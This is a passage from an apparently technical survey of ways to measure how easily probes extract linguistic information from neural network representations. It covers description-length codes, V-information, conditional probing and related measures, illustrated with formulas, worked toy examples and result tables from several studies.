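| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
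| Semantic relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained network has the shorter code in every row. For parts of speech, the untrained network's code is about 50 percent longer. Accuracy is only two points lower on the untrained network, but the probe makes nearly twice as many errors there (4.3 percent against 2.2), so much of the contrast was already visible in the error rate.

Compared with word vectors alone, the trained network shortens the part-of-speech code by 270 kilobits, and the untrained one still shortens it by 168. Voita and Titov write that context helps the untrained network less than half as much as the trained one. This is true of their compression ratios for the online code, but not of the number of bits saved.

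The variational and online codes mostly agree. One exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8 kilobits), even though the trained network is more accurate. The online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the untrained one).

Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with real and random tags using ten MLP probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For real tags, the online code was always shorter at layer 1 (87 to 96 kilobits) than at layer 2 (107 to 116). At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy could also change with the random seed alone, whereas their order by codelength did not.

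This is good evidence that codelength doesn't depend much on the size of an MLP when the task is easy to learn. The claim holds less well for random tags, whose codelength at layer 1 ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits. The ten settings also don't include a linear probe, a different optimizer or a different form of regularization.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that score each word of a prompt by its importance to the model's answer. They used description-length probes and mutual information to test how well the highest scores predict whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory.

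### How more data can reverse a ranking

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares the existing measures by plotting a probe's loss on held-out data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is the height of this *loss-data curve* at one dataset size. Mutual information corresponds to the height that a sufficiently expressive probe would reach with infinite data. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. The curves of two representations can cross, so which one scores better can depend on the size of the dataset.

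They illustrate this with a parity problem. Every input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label is 1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string.

Let $d$ be 100 and let the noisy copy be wrong 10 percent of the time. A probe on the noisy copy can output the copy unchanged and be right 90 percent of the time, regardless of the amount of training data. Each label will then take 0.47 bits to encode, as in the earlier example of nouns and verbs with the same odds.

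A probe on the raw strings has to learn the secret subset. Each labelled string gives a linear equation about that subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If a new string is a sum of earlier ones, its label follows from theirs and adds nothing to the code. Otherwise, both labels are equally likely and the label adds 1 bit. At most 100 strings of 100 bits can be independent, meaning that none is a sum of others, so the code is never longer than 100 bits. Random strings are nearly always independent until there are almost 100 of them, and a few more are usually enough to determine the subset.

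| Examples | Accuracy, noisy copy | Accuracy, raw string | Code, noisy copy | Code, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 90% | 100% | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 469 bits | 100 bits |

Accuracy begins to favour the raw string at just over 100 examples, and codelength at about 213. In between, the two measures disagree.

The calculation assumes a probe that solves linear equations exactly. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are known to be bad at learning parities over many bits, so an MLP might need far more data or never learn the rule. The raw string's loss-data curve therefore depends heavily on how the probe learns.

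### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix how good the predictor must be instead of how much data it gets. The researcher chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a probe solves the task if its expected loss is no higher than that. Let $L(i)$ be the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. *Surplus description length* is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$:

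$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

*Epsilon sample complexity* is the number of examples at which the curve first reaches the line:

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\,n : L(n) \leq \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Ordinary codelength keeps growing with the dataset if the labels are not fully predictable, because encoding each new label takes some bits even with a perfect probe. Surplus description length stops growing once the loss falls below the tolerance, as long as more data never makes the probe worse. If the data run out before then, a researcher can report only a lower bound and knows that it is too early to rank the representations.

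Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on two tasks. For handwritten digits, they compared the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input). For parts of speech, they used Voita and Titov's probe to compare ELMo's layers. They set the tolerance to 0.1 and measured losses and codelengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The small datasets had 60 digits and 461 words, and the large ones had 31,936 digits and 474,838 words.

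| Representation | Codelength, small dataset | Codelength, large dataset | Surplus description length | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, photograph network | 123 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Digits, pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Digits, autoencoder | 94 | 4,898 | over 1,705 | over 31,936 |
| Tags, ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
| Tags, ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
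| Tags, ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

The autoencoder has the shortest code for 60 digits, but for 31,936 digits the photograph network's code is less than half as long as the autoencoder's. ELMo's layer 0 looks best with 461 words but is clearly the worst with the large dataset. No probe reached the tolerance on the small datasets, so the new measures gave only lower bounds there.

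The reversal on ELMo affects only layer 0. Layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2 at both sizes, so these results don't undermine Voita and Titov's preference for layer 1. The sample complexities are rough, because each is the smallest tested dataset size at which the loss was low enough. The true requirements of layers 1 and 2 may differ by more or less than a factor of two.

A fixed tolerance removes the dependence on dataset size, but the ranking can then depend on the tolerance. In the parity example, a tolerance of 0.1 bits favours the raw string, which needs just over 100 examples and has a surplus description length of about 90 bits. The noisy copy cannot reach that loss, so both measures are infinite for it. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy reaches the required loss immediately and has a surplus of zero, while the raw string still needs about 100 examples.

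When an engineer needs a system with a certain error rate, that requirement sets the tolerance. For researchers comparing representations, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as the tolerance. This makes results comparable between studies, but a researcher who wants to know whether a network encodes syntax has no particular reason to choose that loss over another. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and its training procedure.

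### The choice of prior

The code lengths depend on what Alice and Bob agreed on in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on information for learners with limited computation, notes that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. In the variational code, the prior determines the number of bits needed. The weight that took 4.2 bits with a prior centred on 0 would take 1.3 bits if the prior were centred on 2. A complicated probe would take almost no bits if the prior were concentrated on weights that happen to solve the real task.

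The online code has no explicit prior, but the architecture, starting weights and training procedure play a similar role, because they determine which patterns the probe learns from few examples. The division into blocks also affects the code length. If Alice and Bob had divided the 16 labels into blocks of 4 and 12, the probe would have given each of the last 12 labels a probability of 0.8 with representation X. The total would have been 7.9 bits instead of 5.9, even with the same representation and probe.

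Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same agreement for every representation, but it may still be unfair to some of them. Like the nuclear norm, a prior that favours small weights gives an advantage to representations with large activations. A prior over linear probes favours representations that encode the property linearly.

### Bayesian evidence as a score

Immer and colleagues let each representation have the prior that suits it best. If $P$ stands for a combination of probe architecture and prior over the weights, the Bayesian evidence is

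$$p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta.$$

A representation's score is its highest evidence under any $P$, where $P$ is one of three probe architectures with one of a range of penalties on large weights.

By the chain rule of probability, the evidence equals a product of predictions:

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) = \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1},\, h_{1:i},\, P).$$

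Each factor is the probability that a Bayesian probe gives to the next label after learning from the earlier ones. The negative logarithm of the evidence is thus the length of an online code in which Alice and Bob update a Bayesian probe after every single label. In the example with 16 labels, the probabilities for representation X multiply to 0.017, and $-\log_2 0.017$ gives the same 5.9 bits as before. The variational code has the length

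$$L_{\text{var}} = -\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior}),$$

where the posterior is the exact distribution over weights after seeing all the labels. Since the divergence can't be negative, the variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian one with the same prior.

Choosing the best prior for each representation makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the bits needed to tell Bob which prior Alice chose. With three architectures and one penalty strength, this takes a few bits. In one experiment on linear probes, however, Immer and colleagues gave every weight its own penalty strength and fitted all of them to the data. A complete code would then have to include a penalty strength for every weight in the probe.

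Immer and colleagues report that random representations did not do better than pre-trained ones on any of their 28 tasks. Their random vectors were new for every example and contained no information, so they were an easier baseline to beat than the untrained version of ELMo, whose vectors still identified the words. Immer and colleagues also tested a fixed random vector for each word, and these did better than the vectors without information, as expected.

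Immer and colleagues' results on sentences show a limitation that Whitney and colleagues had found in other measures. For two tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and deciding whether one passage implies another, pre-trained representations had hardly more evidence than random ones, and linear probes always did best. Immer and colleagues suspect that the probes were mostly predicting the more common answer. In such a case the evidence still produces a ranking, but the ranking may mean little.

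Comparisons based on Bayesian evidence also depend on dataset size. The parity probe on raw strings was in effect Bayesian, with a uniform prior over the secret subsets, so its codelengths are negative logarithms of evidence. The evidence is higher for the noisy copy at 150 examples and for the raw string at 1,000.

### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires either a tolerance or knowledge of the lowest achievable loss. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the test loss that the finished model actually reaches. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training label $i$ just before the model learns from it, the *excess description length* (EDL) is

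$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i - n\, L_{\text{test}}.$$

In the example with 16 labels, if the final probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each test example, the EDL is 4.7 bits for X and 7.4 for Y. These match the earlier estimates of the probe's description length, but the two measures differ if the probe memorizes labels. The earlier estimate subtracted the final probe's loss on its training labels, whereas EDL subtracts its loss on new ones. If every label is random and the probe eventually memorizes them all, its training loss falls to zero, so its estimated description length is the entire codelength. Its test loss stays at chance, so the EDL is zero on average. EDL therefore separates what the probe learned about the task from what it learned about the particular examples.

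Each example here gets a new random label. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word keeps its label in every sentence, so memorizing the labels also helps on the test data. A probe can therefore have a large EDL on that task, so EDL can't replace a control for word identity.

EDL also can't rank representations on its own. In the parity example, it is about zero for the noisy copy, because there is almost nothing to learn, and 100 bits for the raw string. But it is also zero for a representation from which the probe learns nothing. A low EDL is a sign of easy extraction only if the test loss is also low, so a researcher has to report both.

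Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is not negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. They also prove that the difference between EDL and surplus description length, divided by the number of examples $n$, goes to zero if training approaches the best achievable loss. The total difference can still grow, for example in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ when the model's remaining excess loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

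EDL was developed for fine-tuning, in which the language model's own weights change, to distinguish bringing out a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one. *Bits That Count*, an experimental study that uses EDL, found that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. The formula would work equally well for a probe on frozen representations, where it would measure how much the probe had to learn from the labels. In fine-tuning, a low EDL shows that the whole model needed little new information to do the task, but not how easily a probe could read the relevant property from any particular layer.

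## Ease of extraction relative to a chosen observer

The measures of ease described so far all depend on something outside the representation, such as the family of probes, the prior or the amount of labelled data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence part of the definition. They measure the information that a representation gives to an observer, which the researcher must specify first. Later researchers mostly keep this approach but disagree about which observer to choose.

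### Predictive families and V-information

An observer is a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, called a *predictive family*. Each predictor $f$ takes a representation $r$ and returns a probability for every label, written $f[r]$. It also has to return probabilities when it gets no representation, written $f[\varnothing]$. The *V-entropy* of a property is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach:

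$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](t)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](t)\big].$$

*V-information* is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

The family of predictors must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family outputs some probability distribution for one representation, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that same distribution whatever representation it receives, or if it receives none. An observer can then always ignore the representation, so V-information is never negative. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe whose weights are all zero predicts from its bias terms alone.

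For a linear or MLP probe with a bias term for each label, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ equals the ordinary entropy, so V-information is the entropy minus the cross-entropy of the best probe in the family. Pimentel and colleagues had used almost the same subtraction to estimate mutual information, and they treated any gap between the best probe's predictions and the true probabilities as error. In V-information the gap is part of the quantity, because the observer can only use probes in the family.

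In the earlier example, a label applies when exactly one of two activations is on. If the four cases are equally likely, the label's entropy is 1 bit. The best linear probe gives both answers a probability of 1/2 in every case, so V-information is 0 bits if the family contains only linear probes. It is 1 bit if the family contains MLP probes with a few hidden units.

Xu and colleagues show that mutual information is one special case of V-information, which arises when the family contains every possible predictor. The family then contains the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$, which have the lowest cross-entropy of any predictor, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the conditional entropy and V-information is mutual information.

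Now let the property be a number or a list of numbers, and let every predictor return a Gaussian distribution with mean $Wr + c$ and variance 1/2 in each direction. The negative natural logarithm of this density is $\|t - Wr - c\|^2$ plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\|T - c\|^2 - \min_{W,\,c}\, \mathbb{E}\|T - WR - c\|^2.$$

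The first term is the total variance of the property, and the second is the variance that remains after linear regression. V-information is therefore the variance that the regression explains, which equals $R^2$ times the total variance. If the property has a variance of 4 and the regression explains half of it, V-information is 2 nats. Halving the size of the property's units would raise this to 8 nats, so it makes sense to divide by the total variance when comparing properties.

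### How computation creates usable information

Suppose the next layer in the example with two activations adds a third, which is on only when both of the others are. A linear probe can now add the first two activations and subtract twice the third. The result is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't, so linear V-information rises from 0 bits to 1. Mutual information stays at 1 bit because, by the data-processing inequality, a later layer can't increase it. V-information for an observer with MLP probes doesn't change either.

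Xu and colleagues use encryption to make the same point. Suppose that someone encrypts messages with RSA, a standard scheme whose encryption key is public. As before, encryption does not change the mutual information with, say, the message's topic. An observer who can only run ordinary language-processing programs learns the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. If $X$ is the encrypted text, $d$ the decryption algorithm and $Y$ the topic,

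$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(d(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

Decryption thus creates usable information, and a neural network can create it in the same sense. Pimentel and colleagues had taken the data-processing inequality to mean that probing has no clear goal. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead conclude from the encryption example that estimating mutual information was never the goal.

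V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. An observer limited to fast algorithms can predict such a function's output from its input far better than its input from its output.

### The estimation guarantee

A researcher has only a sample of $N$ examples and finds the best predictors for that sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is probably close to the true V-information if the family is not too flexible. Suppose that the log-probabilities which predictors assign never go outside the range from $-L$ to $L$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

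$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T)\big| \;\leq\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs assigned to $N$ examples. It typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A larger family has a higher complexity and needs more data, but a family that is too small may miss the relation between representation and property.

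Mutual information has no comparable guarantee without assumptions about the data, but this one is loose relative to the size of most probing results. With $L = 5$ nats, 10,000 examples and 90 percent confidence, the second term alone is about 0.35 bits. With a million examples it is still 0.035 bits, and the differences researchers report between layers are often about that size. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best predictor for the sample, which is realistic for linear probes but less so for MLPs.

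Xu and colleagues let users of the measure choose the family, which should describe the computational or statistical limits of the agent they have in mind. Hewitt and colleagues say that a researcher should choose the family for "theory-external reasons" and treat it as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. V-information then measures how well that hypothesis fits. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, is based on a hypothesis about how a network encodes syntax trees.

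V-information doesn't measure how many examples an observer needs, because its definition assumes that the observer already has the best predictor in the family. Hewitt and colleagues therefore regard it as a complement to codelength, although codelength also requires a choice of probe family.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as a vector for the word without its context, from the representation's score. This works badly when the two contain different information. Suppose a property has four equally likely labels, so its entropy is 2 bits. The baseline separates the first two labels from the last two, and the representation separates the odd-numbered labels from the even-numbered ones. Each provides 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the representation adds the 1 bit that the baseline lacks.

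Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both vectors. If $B$ is the baseline, they train one probe on $B$ joined to the representation and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. With cross-entropy as the score, the result estimates conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

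In the example this gives 1 bit, as it should.

The information gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimated in 2020 was also a conditional quantity in theory, but their separate probes sometimes gave negative estimates. A probe that receives both the baseline and the representation avoids the main cause of these negative estimates, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the baseline from the representation.

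Parts of speech were easier to extract from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, but experiments with control tasks had not settled whether this was only because words are easier to identify in the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to revisit this question. They trained linear probes for five properties of English text, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits.

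| Property | Subtracting the baseline, layer 1 | Subtracting the baseline, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Syntactic relations | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

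Layer 1's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for the 17 tags and from 0.04 to 0.01 bits for the fine-grained tags, so at least half of the lead on both tag sets seems to come from information that the word vectors already provide. For syntactic relations, layer 1 keeps most of its lead.

The smallest of these differences may be noise. A probe given both vectors can ignore the baseline, so in theory the conditional result is never below the ordinary one. But for sentiment at layer 1, the conditional result is 0.17 bits and the ordinary result is 0.18, because of rounding or imperfect training. Layer 1 may therefore have no lead left on fine-grained tags.

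Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers. When they subtracted the baseline, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the lost information was already available in the word vectors, while the part that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers. Conditioning made results for syntactic relations more similar across layers but did not change those for named entities or sentiment.

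### Information for an agent with beliefs

V-information gives the observer the best predictor in the family at no cost. Pimentel and Cotterell define an observer that has to learn. Their *Bayesian agent* has a family of predictors, a prior over the parameters, and a set $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ labelled examples that it has seen. After updating on these examples, it believes that the label has probability $p_\theta(t \mid \mathbf{d}_N)$ if it doesn't know the representation and $p_\theta(t \mid r, \mathbf{d}_N)$ if it does. *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference between two cross-entropies:

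$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(t \mid \mathbf{d}_N)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(t \mid r, \mathbf{d}_N)\big].$$

The averages use the true frequencies, so the agent can't gain information just by being confident. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two unrelated variables that an agent wrongly believes are related. In the simplest version, someone tosses two fair coins, and the agent thinks they land on the same side two times out of three. The agent expects seeing the first coin to reduce its uncertainty about the second by 0.08 bits. The mutual information is zero, and the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.09 bits because the agent predicts the second coin worse after seeing the first.

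The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so a network can make a sentence more informative to an agent. Under some technical conditions, as the number of examples grows, the quantity approaches mutual information if the agent's family contains the true probabilities, and V-information for that family otherwise. Codelength, by contrast, grows without bound. According to Pimentel and Cotterell, surplus description length also grows without bound when the parameters are continuous and one subtracts the true entropy of the labels.

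Pimentel and Cotterell define ease of extraction by how little the agent knows about the task, whereas earlier work defined it by the complexity of the probe. They choose priors under which the representation gives the agent no information before it has seen any examples, reasoning that nobody knows in advance how the representation relates to the labels. The researcher then plots this information against the number of examples.

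In English, the curves showed that parts of speech were easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. *Pareto Probing* claims that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a task to distinguish between representations. Pimentel and Cotterell take the differences in English as evidence against this claim, since the task is hard enough when there are few examples.

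Their agents were only roughly Bayesian. A true Bayesian agent averages its predictions over all plausible parameters, but this is impractical for an MLP, so they trained each probe to find the single most probable setting of its parameters. Predictions from a single setting tend to be overconfident when there are few examples, which may explain part of the negative information they found for BERT and its relatives on very small datasets.

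### Observers modelled on the network

A Bayesian agent that starts out knowing nothing about the task is a good model of an engineer with a small labelled dataset, but nothing in the network has to learn from labelled examples in this way. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) choose an observer based on the network, proposing that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. Such a probe measures how much information the component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

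Alain and Bengio's linear probe is a special case, since it has the form of their image classifier's last layer. In the middle of a network other components do the reading. Pimentel and colleagues chose attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. An attention head has two weight matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and uses them to compute a weight for every pair of words $i$ and $j$:

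$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The probe has this form and the same size as a head in the network, but starts with random matrices and learns to predict syntax trees. It scores a tree by multiplying the weights of all the links in it, then divides by the total score of all possible trees:

$$q(\text{tree} \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{tree}'} \prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}.$$

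A sentence of ten words has a billion possible trees, but a result called the matrix-tree theorem gives the total without listing them.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. Their V-coefficient is the share of this information that the probe can extract. The table shows the best layer of each model.

| Model | Layer | V-information (bits) | V-coefficient |
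|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The results were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, though Turkish sentences contained only about 15 bits, probably because they were shorter. The probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the 31.2 bits are an estimate from a larger probe.

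When Pimentel and colleagues forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as a stand-in for the structural probes of earlier work, the best result in English fell from 28 to 23 bits. Those earlier probes may therefore have underestimated how much syntax is available to an attention head.

Pimentel and colleagues then put the learned matrices of BERT's own attention heads into the same formula. None produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees. A head with the right matrices could recover most of the tree, but BERT's heads either don't do this or, as Pimentel and colleagues suggest, each recover a different part.

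The principle is a better reason for choosing an observer than convenience, but the researcher must still decide which component counts as the reader. It could be a single head or the whole network above the layer in question, which is far more expressive and could probably extract more. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a sufficiently expressive component should be able to extract everything, and a probe modelled on it would then measure little more than mutual information.

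### Usable information between two representations

V-information can also measure whether two networks encode the same information. In model stitching, a researcher feeds one network's representation into the upper part of another through a small trained map, the stitcher, and checks how well the combined network performs. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that any increase in loss over the second network's normal loss equals a conditional V-information. This is the information about the task that the second representation adds to the first, for an observer consisting of the second network's upper part and the allowed stitchers.

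Stitching may succeed in only one direction. A network's own layer maps its input to its output, so stitching forwards is trivial, but stitching backwards may fail because the layer may discard information that no stitcher can recover. Almudévar and Ortega therefore test both directions and keep the lower score.

The share of variance explained, as in the linear Gaussian case, also measures how well one representation can reconstruct another. Adding maps to the allowed family can never lower this score. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, unrestricted linear maps with a constant always gave higher similarity than rotations with rescaling, which gave higher similarity than rotations alone. Two representations can therefore look different to an observer limited to a small family of maps but nearly identical to one allowed a larger family.

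Researchers usually compare representations with ready-made measures that don't specify an observer. Almudévar and Ortega found that two of these, centred kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis, closely followed their own score for the family of rotations with rescaling ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91), while a third, SVCCA, followed it less closely (0.65). This suggests that using a ready-made measure implicitly selects an observer, even if the user hasn't considered which one. The comparison covered only fully connected image networks, and none of the experiments included transformers. Almudévar and Ortega think practitioners should choose the family to suit the application, and they regard having to make this choice as an advantage.

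### Observers that stay fixed during training

When researchers follow a property through a network's training, they usually train a new probe at each checkpoint. A rising score may then partly reflect how the probe adapts. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) instead use a fixed observer called a *passive probe*, a random direction in activation space that is drawn once before training and never adjusted. The probe reduces each representation to a single number, and the researcher checks how strongly this number relates to the property.

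The property in their experiments was an example's difficulty, defined as the finished network's error on it. They used 256 passive probes per task and, for comparison, fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint. The table shows the share of variance in difficulty that each kind of observer explained on test data at the start and end of training.

| Task | Passive, start | Passive, end | Fitted, start | Fitted, end |
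|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.189 |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.064 | 0.201 |
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.190 |

(To compute these values, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk fitted a curve from each probe's output to difficulty on separate data. The directions themselves stayed fixed.)

As the network's accuracy in classification rose from 1 to 71 percent, the fitted probe's result also rose sharply, but the passive probes still extracted no information about difficulty. In the other two tasks, both kinds of probe gave better results. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk conclude that the two kinds measure different things.

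Geometry partly explains the difference. The classification network's representations have 192 dimensions. If they varied equally in all directions, a random direction would capture on average only 1/192 of what the best direction captures, or about 0.001 here. A passive probe can do well only if the property accounts for a large part of the variation in the representation, but a fitted linear probe can easily find a property even when it does not.

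In a stricter version, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed from each passive probe everything that the network's final layer has access to. In the task of filling in missing parts of images, these probes explained more of the difficulty than the ordinary passive probes did (0.010 against 0.005). They are the opposite of a probe built on the architectural bottleneck principle, because they measure information that the final layer does not have access to.

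Here the researcher chooses the observer at random, and the choice must not depend on the property. This prevents the researcher from tailoring the probe to the result, but there is no reason to think that any part of the network reads the representation along the randomly chosen directions.

### Observers with a computing budget

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines the observer by the time it has for computing. Let $\tau$ be the time limit and $P$ a program that assigns probabilities to data $X$ within that limit. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting its own length $|P|$ in bits:

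$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}.$$

The length of this program, $S_\tau(X) = |P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the amount of structure the observer can find. The second term, $H_\tau(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the amount of information that still looks random to the observer. A conditional version describes labels given inputs.

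A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random key into a long string. An observer with unlimited computation could work out the key, so for that observer the string contains no more information than the key. If the generator is secure, an observer restricted to polynomial time finds nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity in the string.

An experiment with cellular automata produced both kinds of information. A cellular automaton updates a row of cells, each on or off, by a fixed rule that depends only on a cell and its two neighbours. Language models were given the initial state of 64 cells and had to predict their state after 48 updates. The initial state fully determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero under any rule. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, and entropy and epiplexity relative to the models were both low. They made no progress on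 rule 30, which meant high entropy and low epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, and epiplexity was high.

In theory this observer can have any architecture and is limited only by time, but in practice the search covers neural networks. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the learning curve and the final loss, which Voita and Titov had used to measure the size of a probe. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the divergences between them. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a value several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

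Epiplexity is meant for selecting training data, where high values are desirable because they mean that a model has much to learn. For a probe, conditional epiplexity would measure how much structure an observer must learn to predict the labels from the representation. Extraction would be easy only if both epiplexity and the remaining entropy were low, since epiplexity is also low when the labels look random to the observer.

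The budget would still need a justification. An observer with enough time to run the network could compute the representations from the sentences, and would need to store the network's program only once. Over a large enough dataset, the program's size per label becomes negligible, and the representation loses its advantage over the raw text.

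## Why ease of extraction resists a formal definition

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to pursue ease of extraction but warned that it "is not a trivial notion to operationalize". They knew of no attempt to do so, except possibly V-information. Many attempts now exist, but all depend on the researcher's choice of observer. A better definition would still require such a choice, because a measure that depends only on the data cannot detect ease.

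### Why a neutral measure cannot detect ease

Let $g$ be an invertible recoding of a representation. As the example of encrypted messages showed, a recoding can make a property much harder to extract, so a measure of ease has to change under at least some recodings. Mutual information changes under none:

$$I(T; g(R)) = I(T; R).$$

Any other measure with this property gives the same score to a sentence and to every representation from which one could recover the sentence. A measure of ease has to count some recodings as difficult and others as effortless. Specifying which ones are difficult amounts to describing an observer, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way.

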